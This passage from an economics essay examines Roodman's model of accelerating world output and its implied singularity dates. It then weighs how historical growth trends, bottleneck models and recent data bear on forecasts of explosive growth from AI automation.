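Roodman argues that his model was never well suited to income per head. A society can reinvest part of its output in research, machines, schooling and children, which raise later output. Income per head is a ratio and cannot be reinvested in this way. If population grows faster than output, it can even fall while a society becomes more capable.

This is a good reason to use total output for the centuries before 1800, when better technology mostly increased the population. The argument is weaker for the present, because progress at the frontier now mainly raises income per head.

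A curve for total output uses one B for both of these eras. This assumes that doubling output speeds up growth equally whether the population doubles or income per head does. Richer people can pay for more research, so the assumption is not absurd, but the fit to total output cannot confirm it.

### How well the output curve has done since 1800

Even for total output, the model fits poorly in the period with the best data. Roodman tested it by predicting each observation from only the earlier ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, although by then the fit included the earlier industrial growth. If the model were right, a series of 14 observations would contain three such results in a row about 1% of the time. The last four observations, from 1990 onwards, were all low relative to the model's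 predictions.

The formula for the time left, 1 ÷ (B × g), ignores random shocks and depreciation. It implies that a singularity in 2047 required growth of about 6.5% in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. Growth on that path would reach about 8.7% in 2026, higher than in any year between 1950 and 2019.

Applying the formula to earlier decades shows how the date has moved. The last column treats each period's average growth as the growth rate at its midpoint and sets B to 0.55.

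| Period | Population, % a year | Income per head, % a year | World output, % a year | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 1994 |
| 1960–1973 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2002 |
| 1973–1990 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2039 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2054 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2052 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2065 |

About 60 years passed between the first period and the last, and the implied date of the singularity moved 71 years later. When growth is constant, the singularity always stays the same number of years away.

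Falling birth rates explain only part of the slowdown. Output growth fell by 1.5 percentage points between 1960–1973 and 2010–2019, and slower population growth accounts for a little over half of that. If population had still been growing by 2% a year in the 2010s and income per head had grown at its actual rate, output would have grown by about 4.4% a year, well below 6.5%.

In Kremer's theory, the rate of new ideas depends on the size of the population, not its growth rate. World population rose 2.5-fold between 1960 and 2019, so technology should have advanced faster. If it did not, new ideas must have become harder to find, or something else must have held progress back.

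### Steady growth at the frontier

World income per head is an awkward measure of technological progress because it also rises when poorer countries adopt methods that already exist elsewhere. French income per head grew by 4.0% a year from 1950 to 1973, while France was recovering from the war and catching up with the United States, but by only 0.7% a year from 2000 to 2019.

The United States has been at or near the frontier for much longer. According to Roodman, its income per head has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. At that rate, income per head in 2016 would be about 27 times its 1820 level. If the growth rate had risen with income per head at a B of 0.55, it would have been about six times as high by 2016 as in 1820.

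Growth may have been less steady than it looks. Bolt and van Zanden's correction for 1907–09 cuts estimated American growth between 1910 and 1950 by about a third, and recent growth may be understated because some improvements in goods go unmeasured. Neither problem is likely to be large enough to hide a steady sixfold acceleration.

A conventional forecast starts from this record. The United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Adding 1.7% for growth in income per head gives economic growth of 2.4% a year. Roodman describes growth of 2.5% or less as the reasonable expectation once poorer countries have caught up.

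### A new regime or a pause

Steady growth may be a lasting regime or a pause in a much longer acceleration. Two centuries of steady frontier growth support the first view, but economists have trouble explaining why growth should be steady. Charles Jones has suggested that it ultimately comes from population growth. Roodman objects that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of income per head. His objection is not decisive, since ideas cross borders and world population growth was still speeding up until the late 1960s.

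On the second view, falling birth rates interrupted the acceleration because higher output no longer led to more people. Roodman's model, in which output is reinvested, helps to show why this could matter so much. In the model, φ describes how research gets harder or easier as technology improves. If φ is −3, a 1% improvement in technology reduces what each further dollar of research adds by about 3%.

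If population responds to output, this economy cannot settle into steady growth unless φ is below −9. Roodman estimates φ at about −3 for the United States from 1930 to 2015, using methods from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so ideas getting harder to find would not prevent acceleration. If population instead grows independently of output, the same stability condition gives a threshold of about −1.6, and at −3 the economy settles into steady growth at roughly twice the rate of population growth. The exact numbers depend on illustrative settings, but the same research conditions can produce either acceleration or steady growth, depending on whether population responds to output.

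This also means that steady growth need not last. In the example, population growth of 0.7% a year would support output growth of about 1.5%, or 0.8% per head. Growth would fade if population stopped growing. Lasting growth of 1.7% a year per head would need some other source.

If the acceleration has only paused, growth should pick up once extra output leads to extra research by some route other than more births. AI is the route most often suggested. With a B of 0.55, each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by 46%, from 3% to 4.4% after one doubling and 6.4% after two.

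Until such a replacement arrives, both views predict slow growth, so the slowdown since the 1960s cannot by itself decide between them. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. But the present one has lasted for more doublings of world output than any earlier slowdown in his series. Output more than doubled twice between 1973 and 2019 without growth returning to its 1960–1973 rate. That favours the steady-growth view somewhat, although the figures for the ancient slowdowns are very uncertain.

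Growth in income per head in the most advanced economies would be the most informative measure to watch, because world output can speed up for a decade when large poor countries are catching up, as it did after 2000. If American income per head grew by 4% a year for a decade, and this wasn't a recovery from a slump, the rate would be more than twice the average since 1820 and hard to reconcile with the view that growth has settled at a lasting, steady rate.

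## Using the historical trend in forecasts of AI-driven growth

Some forecasters extend the trend in the long-run series, some count how often growth has sped up, and others treat the series as evidence that more workers produce more ideas. The data can be accurate enough for one of these uses but not for another.

| Purpose | What the data must get right |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend | The exact shape of the curve, and whether growth still follows it |
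| Counting past accelerations | That average growth rose, and roughly when |
| Supporting the theory | That growth rose because there were more people to have ideas |

### Extending the trend

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first such year, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

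That date depends heavily on the growth rate at the start of the forecast. On a curve with scale exponent B, the time growth takes to rise from g₁ to g₂ is:

(1/g₁ − 1/g₂) ÷ B

With a B of 0.55, growth takes 20 years to reach 30% if it starts at 7%, the rate on Roodman's fitted curve in 2019. It takes 46 years from 3.5%, which is close to the actual rate in the 2010s, and 85 years from 2%.

Davidson's more basic objection is that the model assumes more output leads to more people, a link that falling birth rates have broken. Its predictions therefore apply only if something restores that link. AI might, but then the date depends on when such AI arrives, and a curve fitted to past output contains no information about that. *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* also advises against using the model to predict transformative AI, but finds it useful for answering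 the claim that such a change would be unprecedented.

Roodman does not defend the exact date either. He takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. To illustrate a collapse, he adds natural resources to a simulated economy. Plentiful resources make the take-off happen a thousand years earlier, but the growing economy then uses them up and output plunges.

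This reading requires much less precise data than estimating a date does, because it depends only on B being above zero. However, the collapse comes from Roodman's assumption about resource depletion, so the historical series is not evidence for a collapse.

### Counting past accelerations

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that experts forecast better when they also consider how often similar events have happened before. Roodman cites this work as a reason to study the whole history of growth. Davidson describes a simpler version, the "ignorance story", which holds that growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so another rise should not be ruled out.

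The data are good enough to show clearly that growth sped up around the start of farming and again in the last few centuries. Estimating the probability of another acceleration from those two is harder. If accelerations are equally likely in every year, two in about 12,000 years imply a 1% chance of another by 2100. If they are instead equally likely in every doubling of output, the chance is about one in three, since Roodman's series contains only about 15.5 doublings. This second estimate assumes that the economy keeps growing by 3% a year.

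Errors in the ancient data hardly matter here. If output in 10,000 BCE was half of Roodman's estimate, output has doubled one more time since then, and the chance falls only from 34% to 32%. Whether one counts years or doublings matters far more, and that choice depends on what one thinks causes growth.

These figures also include accelerations of any size and speed. In Roodman's series, growth first passed 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the last tenfold increase took about five centuries. An increase from 3% to 30% by 2100 would have to be much faster.

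Past accelerations answer the common objection that 30% annual growth is too far outside experience to take seriously, given that even China averaged only 9.5% between 1979 and 2018. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have led people in 1400 to rule out growth of 0.3%, and people in 1900 to rule out 3%. Only the 1400 example relies on weak reconstructions.

Economists' forecasts may also depend on which data they see. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900–2000, but nothing about the longer-run acceleration of growth or about AI, so their answers are weaker evidence against explosive growth than they appear.

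### How AI could restore the loop from output to ideas

The theoretical argument has four steps:

1. Many people can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and factories doubles output, because the new factories can use existing designs. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles.
2. Until the late nineteenth century, more output led to more people, who produced more output and more ideas.
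3. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to extra workers and growth there stopped accelerating.
4. AI that could do all human work would be a new form of labour. Companies could spend part of their output on more AI workers, so more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

Roodman illustrates the loop with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment then adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now reinvest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36.

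This example ignores the fact that ideas get harder to find. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation that allows for it:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity.
- λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

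If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology improves. AI changes this because more efficient programs let the same computers do more research. If A now measures that efficiency and C is the amount of computing power, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, even if nobody builds another computer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in AI efficiency to population growth among automated researchers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. On that comparison, the population of automated researchers is growing far faster than the human population ever did, since human growth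 never got much above 2% a year.

The long-run series cannot be used to estimate λ or β for AI research. At most, it shows that the loop was strong enough to speed up growth when the extra workers were people. Counting workers may also be the wrong approach. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, in standard models, enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. It therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently AI does them.

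The third step is also disputable. Growth may have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find, in which case AI would help less. Davidson considers this possible but less likely, because in several other models, as in Roodman's, the break in the link between output and population mattered more. The 1880 date fits rich countries better than the world as a whole, where population growth kept rising until the 1960s.

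Little of Davidson's final forecast rests on history, as his probabilities show. He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

Historical evidence affects only the second number. The first was estimated before ChatGPT was released, and AI has since become far more capable. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research, citing the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Raising the first number to 80% and leaving the second at one in three would give a 27% chance of explosive growth, without any new historical evidence.

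### What remains if the history is wrong

If Garfinkel is right about a one-off transition, this theory loses much of its historical support. Davidson notes that Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas were the main cause of growth before the Industrial Revolution. If they were not, an acceleration in the ancient data would not be evidence for the loop, even if the data were good. Garfinkel's case is also stronger because industrial growth began in Britain, which had far fewer people than China or India.

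Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, writes on Cold Takes that if better data showed no smooth acceleration, Roodman's projection would have to be discarded, but the theoretical case for an AI-driven explosion would survive in a somewhat weaker form. Karnofsky also rejects the view that two centuries of steady growth put a very high burden of proof on anyone who predicts a break. A history of separate eras supports his position nearly as well as a smooth curve does, because growth changed dramatically in both.

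Much of the case for explosive growth from AI does not depend on ancient data. Davidson looked at models designed to explain growth since 1900 and found that they typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers easily enough. In these models, higher output funds more machines, which can then run without people.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, appeal to history when they argue that AI could bring back the increasing returns behind past super-exponential growth. But some of their arguments don't depend on the historical trend. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, automating many tasks in less than ten years could cause a short burst of explosive growth even if people still had to do the rest. The main uncertainties in this scenario are how much computing power it takes to replace a worker and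 whether demand for chips would drive up their price.

In another review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth greatly, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not do so. The ancient series is supposed to support the claim about ideas, which is the less robust of the two.

Karnofsky's phrase "somewhat weaker" seems about right for someone persuaded mainly by these models, but anyone who was convinced mainly by how well a curve fits 12,000 years of output should change their mind much more.

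### Bottlenecks

Many economists accept that AI will be important but expect tasks it cannot do to hold back growth. In 2021, William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that explosive growth was approaching and found none. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would happen within about 20 years.

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices at enormous speed while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express the idea in this formula:

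Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With σ set to 0.3, every task is essential.

A permanent bottleneck is compatible with several decades of very fast growth. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and AI does nine of them infinitely fast. If the amount of the tenth stays the same, total output rises only 2.7-fold. If workers had been spread evenly across the ten tasks and all of them move to the tenth, output rises 27-fold. Spread over 40 years, that rise would mean growth of 8.6% a year. Once all the workers have moved, growth depends entirely on how fast people get better at the remaining task.

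Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, one in which machines keep improving as they have across American business and another in which all machines improve as fast as computers.

| | Like American business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per head at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth of income per head later | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |

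In the first future, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The two futures differ because they assume different speeds of machine improvement. That speed is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic".

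Charles Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, in an essay summarised by Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Bottlenecks may differ between fields of research. Benjamin Jones (2025) models their effect together with the share of research tasks AI performs and its productivity at those tasks.

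The time needed for each round of improvement can also be a bottleneck. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity unless that time shrinks towards zero. If every new AI system takes at least a month to train and test, progress could still be extremely fast, but there would be no singularity.

### What recent forecasts rest on

Recent models of AI-driven growth rely much more on modern data than on the long-run series. Jones and Tonetti use American data since 1950. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses trends in AI progress. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research.

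The long-run history still appears in some recent work, mostly as background. Ord cites Kremer as an example of how a feedback loop can produce hyperbolic growth, then builds the argument from equations. Clancy discusses the Industrial Revolution at length in a 2026 essay, but argues against using it as a precedent.

Forecasts now range from 2.5% growth in 2075 to a singularity within six years of automating software research. Correcting the estimate of the world's population in the year 1 would not change either forecast. Measuring how research changes when AI does it would help much more, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as future work.

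### AI's effect on GDP so far

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far comes from building data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the American economy with one in which the AI boom had not happened. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre investment had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect was about 0.6% when he included the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices. Both figures are total increases in the level of GDP over roughly two years, not additions to annual growth.

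The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Investment in data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports.

Estimates that overlook imports can be far too high. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported an earlier calculation by Furman that simply excluded investment in data centres and information technology, which made almost all American growth in early 2025 appear to come from AI. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, estimates of AI investment's share of growth in 2025 ranged from 92% to zero, and Goldman Sachs called its contribution "basically zero". Capital Economics, quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*,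 put the contribution at about 0.3 percentage points.

None of these figures measures the feedback loop, which requires AI to produce enough extra output to pay for more AI and more research. Investors can pay for data centres long before AI makes anyone more productive, so productivity is a better indicator of the loop.

According to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He thinks companies are starting to benefit from AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* cautions that investment in AI infrastructure could explain much of the output growth behind this figure, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a firm that helps companies adopt AI. Carollo and colleagues find that the pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman thinks AI has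 begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

AI's small effects on growth so far are consistent with both slow and explosive forecasts, because in a weak-link model most of the gains come after AI has taken over nearly all tasks. GDP may also understate the gains. Asterisk argues that the problem of valuing new goods affects projections of the far future as much as estimates of the past.

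### Questions to ask about a forecast

1. Does the forecast extend a trend, count past accelerations, or use history to support a theory? An argument for one of these does not justify the others.
2. What growth rate does it start from? If the rate is higher than the latest actual figure, recalculate the date from the actual one.
3. What happens if you remove every figure before 1500? If the conclusion changes, it depends on estimates that could easily be wrong.
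4. If it uses past accelerations to estimate a probability, does it count them per year or per doubling of output, and why?
5. How does extra output lead to extra workers or research, and is that happening yet?
6. How much of human work does AI have to take over, and what if people must always do the last few tasks?
7. Does "explosive" mean a short burst, decades of growth above 30%, or a curve that reaches infinity?
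8. If it cites AI's effect on GDP, does the figure measure spending on AI or what AI has added to productivity?
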